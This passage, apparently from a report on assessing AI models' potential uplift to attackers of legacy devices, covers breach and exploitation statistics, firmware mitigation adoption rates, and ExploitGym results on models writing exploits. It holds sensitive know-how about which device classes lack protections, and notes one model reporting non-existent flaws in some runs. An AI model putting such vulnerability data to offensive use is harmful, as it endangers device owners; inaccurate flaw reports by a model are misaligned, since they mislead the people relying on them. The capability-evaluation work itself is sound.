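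The 43 days can only describe flaws that were fully fixed, since nearly three quarters were not. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations partly fixed 58% and left 16% untouched. "Partly" could mean that a company patched 199 laptops out of 200, or only one. If each flaw affected the same number of machines in every organisation, between 16% and 74% of the affected machines remained unpatched. The 74% matters more for an attacker who needs a single way in, but an assessor estimating the share of devices at risk has to use the whole range.

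Fixes also lag behind attacks. Eclypsium, citing the same Verizon data, reports that organisations had fixed only 12% of these flaws by the time CISA listed them, compared with 17% in 2024.

Edge devices did better than average in the previous year's data. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports from Verizon's 2025 edition that organisations fully fixed 54% of flaws in edge devices and VPNs, with a median of 32 days. Over the same period they fully fixed 38% of CISA-listed flaws in general, although Verizon may have selected the edge flaws differently. So administrators don't seem to be ignoring patches for edge devices, though a fix rate for supported firewalls is not evidence about unsupported ones.

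### How often intrusions begin with an exploit

Verizon and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, report that exploits start a similar share of intrusions. In Verizon's data, which cover November 2024 to October 2025, 31% of breaches began with an exploit and 13% with stolen or abused credentials. Exploits overtook credentials for the first time in the report's 19 editions. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), exploits account for 32% of the firm's 2025 investigations and were the most common way in for the sixth year running.

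Verizon and Mandiant each base their percentage only on cases where they could identify the way in. Verizon also excludes breaches caused by errors and by insiders misusing their access. Mandiant counts an attack as an "exploit" only if it uses a flaw with a CVE identifier, the public serial number for a known flaw. It puts guessed passwords and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, under "other", so the 32% leaves out some of the simplest attacks on old systems.

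Incident data also miss some classes of system almost entirely. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. If criminals hijack 10,000 home cameras to flood a website with traffic, or an intruder stops the pumps at a water plant, the event may leak no data, in which case it counts as an incident rather than a breach. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hire investigators. An assessor who weighted classes by their share of recorded breaches would give cameras and controllers almost no weight, however often attackers used them.

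The split between edge devices and other systems is hard to interpret. Servers appear in 84% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report and network devices in 5%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Eclypsium emphasizes that the network device figure has more than tripled from 1.5%, but also notes that Verizon now counts some remote-access cases under network devices instead of servers.

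That change may explain most of the rise. DomainTools, a security company, reports that in the 2025 edition, 20% of breaches involved an exploit and 22% of the exploited flaws were in VPN and edge devices. Multiplying these gives about 4.4% of breaches, close to the 5% in the new edition. This is only a rough check, because the two percentages cover slightly different sets of cases, but it fits a steady, high share for edge devices better than a sudden tripling.

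The upper limit for the new edition is similar. Verizon's 31% applies to 19,905 breaches, so about 6,170 began with an exploit. Edge devices were involved in 5% of roughly 22,000 breaches, or about 1,100. Even if all of those began with an exploit, edge devices would account for about 18% of exploit-led breaches. More than four fifths would have started elsewhere, mostly on servers.

Systems that make up a small share of the total can still deserve attention. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that target VPN gateways and routers because security software doesn't run on them. The attackers capture passwords passing through the device and may never need to touch a workstation. One of their backdoors, which Mandiant calls BRICKSTORM, has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

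### Catalogues of exploited flaws

CISA's catalogue is the best known list of flaws that attackers have used, but it is short. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 82 newly exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue and 239 in Flashpoint's own. VulnCheck added 495 over the same six months. Its canaries detected attackers exploiting 61 of those, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

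Much of the gap depends on which organisations were looking for exploitation. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress website software, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, while CISA was first for 19. Garrity also links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to the WordPress specialists, who began assigning CVE identifiers to plugin flaws on a large scale. A third of VulnCheck's new entries are now in content management systems, the software that runs websites. An assessor who used CISA's catalogue instead would see a different mix of systems, even though the attackers' behaviour was the same.

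A catalogue also lists flaws, and one flaw may affect ten devices or ten million. An assessor can use it to learn that attackers target a class of system. VulnCheck's entries for the first half of 2026, for example, include flaws in home routers from brands such as Tenda, D-Link and Netgear, and in corporate firewalls from Cisco and Palo Alto. The assessor needs other sources to find out how many of those routers are in use or have been attacked.

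Most flaws never enter these catalogues. VulnCheck's new entries equalled 1.4% of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share fell because publications grew by 45% over the previous six months, while exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Flashpoint found that 19% of the 21,667 flaws it collected, or about 4,100, already had public or working exploit code, and it saw attackers use 239 flaws.

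If thousands of flaws have exploit code and attackers use only a few hundred of them, a shortage of exploits isn't always what limits attackers, and a model that writes more exploits might provide less uplift than its test score implies. But much public exploit code only demonstrates that a flaw exists, and a model could supply the skill needed to make that code work reliably on a real target. The counts alone are not enough to show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ by class.

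### From disclosure to exploitation

Kutscher gives Mandiant's mean time to exploit as an estimated −7 days, meaning that on average attackers used a flaw a week before its patch came out. Garrity reports a median of 80 days after publication, down from 120 days in 2025. The two figures look incompatible, and an assessor who used only one would misjudge patch delay.

Mandiant works from its own investigations and measures against the patch, while VulnCheck takes every flaw that entered its catalogue and measures against the CVE publication date. The largest difference between their figures may be that one is a mean and the other a median. For example, if attackers first exploited one flaw 388 days before publication and three others 70, 90 and 200 days after it, the mean would be −7 days and the median 80. The share of zero-days in this example, one in four, is close to the 23.43% of flaws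 in Garrity's data that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication.

That last percentage is the most useful of the three for sorting test targets. For roughly a quarter of exploited flaws, prompt patching would have made no difference to the first victims. Attackers began exploiting the rest after the flaws were public, so which systems were still vulnerable depended on how quickly their owners patched. The share is fairly stable, as VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024 and 28.96% for 2025.

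A zero-day also becomes an N-day as soon as the patch appears, and attackers keep exploiting it. Mandiant believes that at least four groups exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the April 2025 patch, and it tracked six more afterwards. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before its patch, and another three did so after it.

Some attacks happen very fast. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 reached VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days, sooner than Verizon's median organisation finishes patching. But this group has barely grown, from 196 flaws in the first half of 2024 and 194 in 2025. In its press release for the breach report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon claims that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. VulnCheck's median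 has also fallen, but from four months to under three.

For unsupported devices none of these delays matters much, because no patch is coming.

### Weaknesses that need no memory error

The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and SharePoint, all large business servers that faced the internet. SAP NetWeaver lacked a permission check, so anyone could upload files to the server. Oracle's software failed to check who was connecting. SharePoint rebuilt program objects from data that strangers sent, so a crafted message could make it run commands. None of the three is a memory-safety error, so canaries, ASLR and non-executable memory would not have stopped them.

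The pattern extends beyond those three. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user action, up from 53% a year earlier. Disclosures of flaws where a function lacks a login check rose by 247%.

Cheap network devices have the same kind of weakness. Forescout, which sells security for connected equipment, used AI agents to search OpenNDS, free software that shows the login page on guest Wi-Fi and runs on many routers and gateways. The agents found four new flaws. Two are command-injection flaws, which let an attacker's text reach the device's command line, one uses up the device's memory until it fails, and one is a buffer overflow that might lead to code execution. A protected build would make the buffer overflow harder to exploit, but the command-injection flaws would be just as easy to exploit.

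Industrial equipment can be even easier to attack. Older industrial protocols such as Modbus have no login, so a controller that uses one will carry out a correctly formed command from anyone who can send it. The controller may have no flaw in the usual sense. The attacker needs no exploit but does need to know what the equipment does, because changing a value at random is unlikely to cause the intended harm.

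Suppose that attackers can reach 1,000 controllers. Of these, 400 accept commands without a login, 200 still have the factory password, and 300 of the remaining 400 were built without standard mitigations. An assessor who counted only the 300 would conclude that 30% are easy targets, when 90% are. Even if every vendor switched on every mitigation, the 600 controllers with no login or a factory password would be just as open. An assessor therefore has to record these weaknesses in a separate column, next to the adoption rate of mitigations, and should not expect an exploit-writing test to measure them.

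### What is known about AI in attacks on legacy equipment

There is now plenty of evidence that attackers use AI, but much of it is about ordinary tasks. In Verizon's data, the median attacker used AI help for 15 documented techniques, and some used it for 40 or 50. When attackers had AI write malware, it mostly repeated familiar work. For the median example, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved techniques with one known example or none.

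Verizon thanks two Anthropic employees among its research partners, so at least some of this evidence probably comes from people Anthropic caught misusing its models. Skilled attackers who run their own models would be harder to detect. The figures also count only techniques, so they don't show how often the target was an old router or a factory controller.

Mandiant has found malware that queries a language model while it runs, and a password stealer that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer. But it does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributes the vast majority of them to human and systemic failures. CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI. Both judgements cover 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

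Garrity looked for an effect in newer data on 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for all flaws published in that half-year. He concludes that warnings about AI-found flaws have been overblown so far, but leaves open whether exploitation will increase as the strongest models become more widely available. However, his data covers only flaws that defenders disclosed, so it misses any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

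Models show more ability in laboratory tests than in the incident data. Forescout gave eight models released by early 2026 a simple program with a known type of flaw, and four of them wrote a working exploit on their own. Two also solved a harder version. In three of five runs on OpenNDS, Claude Opus 4.6 found a real, exploitable flaw, including one flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed. In the other two runs, it reported flaws that didn't exist. A more elaborate set of agents produced 72 alerts, two of which held up when checked.

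These results are for software that legacy devices use, not for the devices themselves. The agents had the source code, and Forescout checked the results on a virtual machine that could be restarted after a crash. Nobody attacked a router in service. RAND's forecast about novices, discussed earlier, does not document an intrusion either.

When investigators report an AI-assisted attack on a water plant or an unsupported firewall, "assisted" can mean anything from a translated phishing email to an agent that ran the whole operation. An assessor should note which steps the model carried out, whether the attacker reached the equipment or only the office network next to it, and whether the way in was an unpatched flaw, a factory password or a missing login. The way in matters because an exploit-writing model adds little where no exploit is needed. Records of an attacker's conversations with a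 model can show the attacker's requests and the model's account of what it did, but not what happened inside the plant.

A low number of confirmed cases would be weak reassurance. Kutscher notes that edge devices have little storage, cannot run normal security tools and often hold malware only in memory, which leaves investigators with few traces. Nobody investigates attacks on home cameras. If AI-assisted attacks on old equipment became common, incident reports would probably be among the last places they appeared.

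### Recording count, reach and consequence separately

A controller at a water plant and a camera in a living room count equally in a tally of unsupported devices, so the assessor also needs to record reach and consequence for each class of system. Reach is the share of systems in the class that an attacker can send input to, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack on one of them.

An internet scan finds only the systems that attackers can reach directly. In a hypothetical class of 100,000 controllers, 3,000 are reachable from the public internet. Attackers break into the office networks of 10% of the other owners in a year, and from there they can reach half of the controllers on those networks. That adds 97,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 4,850 controllers, for a total of 7,850, or about 8% of the class, compared with 3% from the scan alone.

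The second route may be quick, because criminals who break in often hand their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median delay before that group arrives fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 30% of the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by a different group, twice the share of the year before.

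Consequence is harder to quantify, and it doesn't always depend on the device alone. CISA warns that attackers use unsupported edge devices as entry points into modern, supported networks. An old VPN gateway may hold nothing of value itself but give access to a hospital's network, so its consequence should be that of the network. With cameras, the number under an attacker's control matters. Losing control of one does little harm to anyone but its owner, but an attacker who controls 100,000 can knock large websites offline, so the harm isn't simply proportional to the number of cameras.

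| Invented example | Number in use | Reach | Directly or indirectly reachable | Consequence of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported home cameras | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | Loss of privacy for one household |
| Unsupported water-plant controllers | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | Possible loss of supply for a town |

Cameras make up 99.8% of these devices, so a test suite weighted only by count would contain almost no controllers, while one weighted only by consequence would leave out the cameras. Keeping count and consequence in separate columns makes the choice of weighting visible and lets readers with different priorities redo the calculation, which a later section works through.

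Storing the three entries separately also makes errors easier to correct, because they come from different sources and change at different speeds. A water company can make its controllers harder to reach in an afternoon by moving them behind a firewall, while the number of controllers stays the same for years. An assessor who stored only a combined score could not update one part of it.

CISA's directive BOD 26-04 already asks agencies to judge flaws in a similar way. As Garrity describes it, the directive sets patching deadlines as short as three days based on evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, its technical impact, and whether the system is publicly exposed. The number of affected devices is not among these factors, which makes sense for an agency deciding what to patch first on its own network. But estimating what a model could do across a whole country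 also requires that number.

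## Measuring which protections deployed systems have

An assessor can't tell from count and reach how hard a device is to exploit once an attacker can send it input. That depends partly on the adoption rate of each mitigation, which is the share of binaries, devices or vendors in a dataset that have the mitigation. A binary is a compiled file, either an executable program or a library that several programs share. Researchers can check binaries for mitigations without owning the device, because many vendors publish their firmware images, the files that update a device, on their websites.

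Published adoption rates for position-independent code on similar devices range from 2.5% to 75%, and both figures come from the same report. Studies disagree mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Reading protections out of firmware

Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, used crawlers to download 18,020 firmware images from 38 vendors, a few of which are open-source projects. The images covered 4,470 products and dated from 1998 to 2021. The researchers then had to unpack each image, which for a Linux device is usually a compressed bundle of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and a file system with the device's programs. This worked for 10,685 images (59.3%). Of the 7,335 failures, 4,277 were encrypted or did not run Linux, and the unpacking tool could not identify the contents of the other 3,058.

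This left nearly three million binaries, which Yu and colleagues checked for traces of each mitigation. Code with canaries calls a function that stops the program and prints a warning, so they searched for the function's name, or for the text of the warning where the vendor had removed the names. A file's header shows whether the program can load at any address and whether it specifies a non-executable stack. They also looked for read-only relocations and for Fortify Source, a compiler option that replaces risky C functions with versions that check the size of the data.

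Searching for the warning text matters because existing tools look only for names and missed the canaries in hundreds of binaries. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025), a study of VR headsets, also looks only for the name, so it could undercount canaries in programs whose makers built the libraries in and stripped the names out.

To identify kernel protections, Yu and colleagues used the list of build settings if the image contained one, and otherwise searched the kernel for functions that belong to each protection. They could analyse 3,347 of the 7,977 kernels for at least one protection.

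A mitigation present in a file may have no effect on the device. Position-independent code helps only if the kernel has ASLR switched on, and a non-executable stack needs a processor that enforces it. *Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, used a similar method on home routers and checked neither condition. A kernel that supports ASLR can also start with it switched off, so a researcher has to run the firmware or examine a real device to find out whether it is on.

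Other errors make adoption look lower than it is. Vom Dorp and Helmke found that their tool often misclassified fragments from failed unpacking as unprotected binaries, along with kernel modules, which it cannot judge properly. They therefore consider their figures underestimates, though still good enough for comparing routers. None of these methods shows whether a program on a device ever runs, or how many people own the device.

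### Embedded Linux devices against a desktop system

For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the same checks on about 34,000 binaries from Debian, a widely used Linux distribution for desktops.

| Protection | Embedded devices | Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Read-only relocations, partial or full | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| Non-executable stack (executables only) | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Fortify Source | 22.5% | 55.6% |
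| Position-independent code (executables only) | 11.6% | 94.0% |

The gap is widest for position-independent code, so on most of these devices the main program would load at a predictable address even with ASLR on. The relocation figures overstate protection because they also count the weaker, partial form.

Kernels had even less protection, mostly because of their age. The researchers could check 2,831 kernels for the kernel's version of canaries, and 159 of them (5.6%) had it. But 2,078 of the 2,831 came from versions older than the protection, and the rate among the remaining 753 was 21%. None of the 2,062 kernels checked for address randomisation had it, but only 14 were new enough to support it.

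Hardware limits explain some of the missing protections in ordinary programs. Linux needed an executable stack on devices with MIPS processors, which are common in routers, until a kernel patch in 2016. But Yu and colleagues deliberately chose Linux devices, most of which have hardware that can support these protections, and vendors differed greatly. The router maker AVM had canaries in 81.5% of its binaries, while 11 of the 34 vendors with usable file systems had none.

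The researchers chose not to contact the vendors, so they inferred from the firmware why protections were missing. Many vendors assemble their systems with automated tools such as Buildroot, which did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after the compiler did. Vendors also used versions of Buildroot that were five years old on average. They reused binaries heavily, so files compiled without protections spread across products and even between companies. The protections' effects on speed and file size may matter too. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, all five protections together slowed a standard set of test programs by 10.9% and made the files 17.3% larger.

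Devices that face the internet were no better protected than others. Routers had canaries in 4.1% of their binaries, compared with 10.4% for devices with less networking, such as radio players.

Yu and colleagues also examined 1,360 binaries affected by a known flaw in a software kit from the chipmaker Realtek. Only 3.5% had canaries and 2.5% were position-independent. An earlier calculation in this report assumed that flaws are spread evenly between protected and unprotected systems, so it understates the exposure if flaws are more common in unprotected binaries. However, 3.5% is close to the rate for most vendors in the dataset, as the next calculation shows, so the Realtek result may only reflect which companies used the kit.

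### How the unit changes the answer

The 29.7% for canaries is an average over binaries. If each vendor counts equally, the average is 10.7%. Without QNAP and Synology, two makers of network storage devices, the average over binaries drops to 3.28%.

QNAP and Synology supplied about 1.67 million of the 2.96 million binaries. Canaries were present in 80.1% of QNAP's 296,000 binaries and 43.6% of Synology's 1,375,400, or roughly 837,000 in total. That is 95% of the approximately 880,000 binaries with canaries in the whole dataset.

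Storage devices carry far more software than routers. Synology's images held about 2,000 binaries each and Tenda's about 130, so one Synology image counted as much as 15 from Tenda. Because the researchers also counted every firmware version they found, a file in ten versions of the same product entered the average ten times. Only 8.9% of the binaries were unique, so the dataset contains far fewer than three million independent observations.

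An average over vendors has the opposite problem, because it gives Haxorware, with a single unpacked image, the same influence as Netgear, with 980 file systems. A compromise is to weight each vendor's rate by its number of file systems, which gives about 7.7% using the vendor figures Yu and colleagues published. That stops storage devices from dominating because of their size, but a vendor that publishes every old version still counts for more than one that publishes only the latest.

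| Way of averaging the canary figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Every binary counts equally | 29.7% |
| Every vendor counts equally | 10.7% |
| Every unpacked file system counts equally | about 7.7% |
| Every binary counts equally, without QNAP and Synology | 3.28% |

None of these figures is the share of devices in use that have canaries. To estimate that share, an assessor needs the number of each vendor's devices in use, from sales figures or scans. Separate estimates for storage devices and routers are also better than a choice between 29.7% and 3.28%, because 29.7% describes neither group well.

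Even a correct adoption rate for one device can mislead, because attackers need only one unprotected program that they can reach. Suppose a router has canaries in 190 of its 200 binaries, a rate of 95%. If the web server behind the login page is among the other ten, it has no canary to detect a stack overflow. An assessor with time to inspect a few devices in detail learns more from the programs that accept network input than from the rest of the file system.

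### Why other studies give different figures

Forescout's *Rough Around the Edges* reports the highest figure for position-independent code. Forescout and the software-analysis company Finite State examined the latest firmware available in January 2024 for five cellular routers, which connect industrial and other equipment to the internet. On average, 75% of binaries were position-independent, more than six times the rate that Yu and colleagues found.

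But the 75% includes libraries and kernel modules, which have to be able to load at different addresses anyway. Among executables alone, Forescout found 2.5%. Yu and colleagues' 11.6% also covered only executables, so the newer routers did worse on the same measure. Counting only executables raised the figure for non-executable stacks from 65% to 100%.

Vom Dorp and Helmke also count libraries as position-independent, which helps explain why they report the feature in more than half of the files they checked. They sampled the latest firmware for 122 routers from seven vendors in the European retail market and could unpack it for 109 of them. They excluded products past their end of life. They also excluded routers supplied by internet providers, because they could not obtain or decrypt the firmware. Only one vendor had canaries in more than 5% of its executables, which agrees well with the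 4.1% that Yu and colleagues found for routers.

Encryption may bias all of these samples, though it is hard to say in which direction. A vendor that encrypts its firmware may also be careful about compiler settings, or it may only want to hide its code from competitors.

An earlier survey of embedded operating systems by Abbasi and colleagues measured which protections the systems supported, not which were in use. It counted a feature if the system offered it on at least some hardware, even if it was off by default. Of 42 systems, 20 supported non-executable memory, 17 supported canaries and 13 supported ASLR. OpenWrt, an open-source Linux system for routers, supported all three. In OpenWrt's own images from 2020 and 2021, however, Yu and colleagues found that 99.9% of executables had a non-executable stack but no binary had canaries and no executable was position-independent. Classifying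 these images by supported features would have put them in the same class as a desktop computer.

Many devices that don't run Linux contain a microcontroller, a small chip with its own memory, and run either a minimal operating system or none. *Where's the "up"?!* (2024), a study of devices with Arm's Cortex-M chips, examined 1,797 firmware samples and found canaries in one. Only 24 used the memory protection unit, hardware that can make data areas non-executable. Of the 66 samples that ran the operating system FreeRTOS, 59 used a different safeguard, a check that detects when a task outgrows its stack.

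*We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), which studied teams in a contest to build secure devices, also cites large-scale samples in which fewer than 0.2% of microcontroller firmware had canaries. Misunderstanding may be one reason. In interviews, some participants thought they would have to insert the canary code by hand, and one did not know that compilers could do it. Commercial developers may know more, but if some share this misunderstanding, it would explain part of the low rate.

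In 2024, Balgavy and Muench's *FIRMLINE* tried to automate the analysis of non-Linux firmware. Of 21,755 samples, 756 reached the security checks, and 42 of those (5.6%) accessed the memory protection unit, compared with 1.3% in the Cortex-M study. The difference could easily come from the mix of devices. Among the most reliably identified images, none of 307 from an earlier collection of device firmware accessed the unit, while 24 of 161 from inside Android phones did.

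Their tool also had trouble finding where in memory a program is supposed to sit. For the 307 images from the earlier collection, its result matched that of the tool built by the collection's makers only 43 times. A wrong address can make the code that follows unreadable, so their tool may have missed some protections. A manual check of 30 images, a small sample, found no such errors.

| Study | Sample | Canaries | Position-independent code or ASLR | Non-executable memory |
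|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Linux firmware from 1998 to 2021, by binary | 29.7% | 11.6% of executables | 76.2% of executables |
| Vom Dorp and Helmke | Routers on sale in March 2022, by file | Above 5% at one vendor of seven | More than half, libraries included | More than half |
| Forescout | Five cellular routers, January 2024, executables only | 35% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 42 operating systems, by support | 17 systems | 13 systems | 20 systems |
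| *Where's the "up"?!* | 1,797 Cortex-M samples | 1 sample | Not stated | At most 24 samples |
| Balgavy and Muench | 756 Arm samples without Linux | Not measured | Not measured | At most 42 samples |

The last two entries for non-executable memory are upper limits, because firmware can use the memory protection unit without making any area non-executable.

### Whether new firmware is better protected

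Yu and colleagues found no clear improvement in most protections for ordinary programs. The exception is the non-executable stack, whose use rose from almost 0% of executables before 2010 to nearly 100% in the most recent firmware. The average of 76.2% is therefore too high for old devices and too low for new ones. Kernel canaries also became more common as vendors moved to newer kernels.

Averages by year can jump when one large vendor releases a lot of firmware, so the researchers also followed individual products. Of 699 products with several firmware versions, 83 gained canaries between the first version and the last, 121 lost some, and most did not change. They also tracked about 279,000 binaries that stayed in a product from one version to another. For every protection, more than 99% of these binaries had the same status at the end.

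An earlier study by the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a US nonprofit, found a similar pattern. It covered 4,956 firmware versions from 22 manufacturers, according to Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices* (2019). Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* reports the study's findings that updates were more likely to remove protections than add them and that no vendor showed a positive trend over 15 years. One member of Yu's team worked at the lab, so the two studies are not fully independent.

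Vom Dorp and Helmke found about the same level of protection in 2022 as their institute had reported in 2020, although two vendors had started using read-only relocations on more devices. They compared the two years only in general terms because they had changed their detection script. They also left out Fortify Source because they could not confirm that their test for it was reliable, which is a reason to be cautious about other studies' figures for it.

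Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover other kinds of device. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) examined firmware from a Holy Stone drone and found that most executables lacked canaries, read-only relocations and position-independent code. The maker built the system with a 2018 release of Buildroot, which had fully supported canaries for about five years, so the tool's age doesn't explain why they are missing. Either nobody turned them on, or a supplier provided the binaries ready-made. This one example shows that such firmware was still around in 2026, but not how common it is.

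*Missing Mitigations* (2025), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes protections missing from UEFI firmware, the software that starts a computer before Windows or Linux loads. A laptop that most tests would count as a hardened target may therefore have weakly protected firmware.

### Memory-safe code and memory tagging

Some phones, unlike most routers, have protections beyond the standard mitigations. Part of Android's code is written in memory-safe languages, and some newer phones have processors with memory tagging. For these protections too, the result can differ several-fold depending on the unit of measurement.

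A developer might publish memory-safe code as a share of new code or of all code, or publish the share of flaws that are still memory errors. If a phone operating system has 50 million lines of C and C++ and grows by 2 million lines a year, half of them in memory-safe Rust, then Rust makes up 50% of new code but only 3 ÷ 56 = 5.4% of all code after three years. The benefit could be larger than 5.4% suggests, because new code may contain more undiscovered flaws than code that people have tested and repaired for years. Neither percentage is the share of phones protected, since every phone with that version of the system has the same mix of code.

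Memory tagging needs processor support, so people get it only when they replace their phones. Suppose that 30% of phones sold in the last two years support it, that no earlier phone does, and that people keep a phone for four years. With steady sales, half of the phones in use are less than two years old, so 0.5 × 30% = 15% have the hardware. If the feature is switched on for a third of those, it protects 5% of phones in use. An estimate of exposure that used the 30% figure for new phones would overstate the share protected by a factor of six.

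The technologies also differ in strength. *How Memory-Safe is IoT?* (Safronov, Allott and colleagues, 2024) classes Rust and the CHERI processor design as deterministic, meaning that they always stop the errors they cover. Tagging is probabilistic, because a stray pointer may happen to carry the right tag. But it needs fewer changes to existing code and hardware than Rust, which requires rewriting the code, or CHERI, which requires new processors.

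Safronov and colleagues found 17,341 occurrences of known flaws in 502 router firmware images and calculated that full memory safety would remove 74% of them. They identified the flaws from the software versions in each image and used a language model to decide which involved memory, so the 74% is a rough estimate of what routers could gain. It doesn't measure how many routers have any of these technologies.

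### How long an old measurement stays useful

Most of the data from Yu and colleagues is now at least five years old, but it still matters because many devices from that period remain plugged in and vendors rarely add protections through updates. In *Forensic Analysis of SOHO Router Binaries*, Ness (2024) compared several firmware versions for each of five routers and found that BusyBox, a file that combines many standard Linux tools, rarely changed over months or years of updates. An owner who installs every update may still be running the original unprotected binaries.

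With steady sales and a device lifetime of L years, devices sold in the last t years make up t ÷ L of those in use. If a share *n* of new devices has a protection and a share *o* of older ones had it, the share in use is:

(t ÷ L) × n + (1 − t ÷ L) × o

If routers last eight years, those sold by the end of 2021 will make up 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% of routers in use at the end of 2026 (t = 5). This example uses 3.3% as a rough proxy for the share of these older routers that have canaries. If every router sold since then had canaries, the overall share would be 62.5% + 0.375 × 3.3% = 64%. If vendors changed nothing, it would still be 3.3%. Narrowing this range requires a sample of recent firmware. With a lifetime of 12 years, the upper figure falls to 44%.

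Recently released firmware can also contain old software. In the data from Yu and colleagues, vendors built kernels an average of 65 months after the kernel version came out. Among the five routers Forescout examined in January 2024, the oldest kernel dated from April 2014 and the newest from October 2023. An assessor should record the firmware's release date and the age of its components.

### What to record with each adoption rate

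An adoption rate needs a date, a unit and a description of the sample, including what the researchers could not unpack. Studies also need to report the share of binaries or devices that have several protections together, because an attacker faces whatever combination is on the device. Most studies instead publish a separate percentage for each protection.

The percentage of executables with each protection doesn't determine how many have all of them or none. Among the main type of executable in the study by Yu and colleagues, 30.9% had canaries, 75.5% had a non-executable stack and 11.7% were position-independent. If the protections occur independently, 2.7% have all three and 15% have none. Without that assumption, anywhere from 0 to 11.7% could have all three, and anywhere from 0 to 24.5% could have none.

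The evidence suggests that protections cluster, so the share of systems with all of them and the share with none would both be higher than multiplying the individual rates implies. Vom Dorp and Helmke found that one vendor enabled all four of the protections they checked on almost all of its devices, while the average device from three other vendors had almost none. Forescout saw a similar split. Digi and Teltonika used canaries and read-only relocations on most executables, Acksys used read-only relocations widely but not canaries, and MDEX and Unitronics used neither on most. All five had a non-executable stack, and none used position-independent code widely.

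A record for that study might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | Latest firmware on 17 January 2024, with kernels released between 2014 and 2023 |
| Unit | Executables, averaged within each image and then across images |
| Sample | Five cellular routers, chosen from 290 images for popularity and because tools could analyse them |
| Joint presence | By image: two with canaries and read-only relocations on most executables, one with only the relocations, two with neither |
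| Runtime check | None reported for the protections |

The sample in the third row includes only firmware that the tools could read, so it provides little evidence about routers with encrypted images.

Patch status belongs in the record too, because unpatched devices may also be more likely to lack protections. In Forescout's sample of five routers, the two best protected, from Digi and Teltonika, also had the newest components and the fewest known flaws. Five routers are too few to establish a pattern, but if this holds more widely, an assessor who treats patching and protection as independent will underestimate how many devices lack both.

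Version numbers are a poor guide to patch status. MDEX and Teltonika had fixed a serious flaw in pppd, a program that sets up network connections, without changing its version number, so a version check would have wrongly listed their products as vulnerable. Unitronics had written its own fix, but Forescout ran the program and confirmed that an attacker could still trigger the flaw.

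## Choosing the test targets

An assessor who has counts, reach and adoption rates for each class of system still has to decide which programs and devices to test a model on. Building new targets can take months, so it makes sense to first check how well existing tests cover the classes in use.

### ExploitGym with protections off and on

ExploitGym gives useful public evidence of how much protections matter, because Wang and colleagues tested the same flaws with and without them. Each target holds a secret value that only a program with higher privileges can read, and the model has two hours to obtain it. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the flaw named in the task.

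For ordinary programs, a tester can switch off canaries and ASLR, including position-independent code. For V8, the tester can switch off ASLR and the heap sandbox. For the kernel, the tester can switch off the randomisation of its address in memory and the restrictions on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged program reach more of the kernel's code.

Wang and colleagues first ran all 898 tasks with these protections off. They then switched the protections on and reran only the tasks that each model had solved. The table shows the number of successes before and after.

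| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
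| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

A tester who used only protected targets would have scored the last four models at zero, although all of them could exploit some unprotected programs. The protections also reduced the two best models' successes by different proportions. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, but GPT-5.5 kept the larger share in the kernel. An assessor therefore can't assume that protections will reduce every model's successes by the same proportion.

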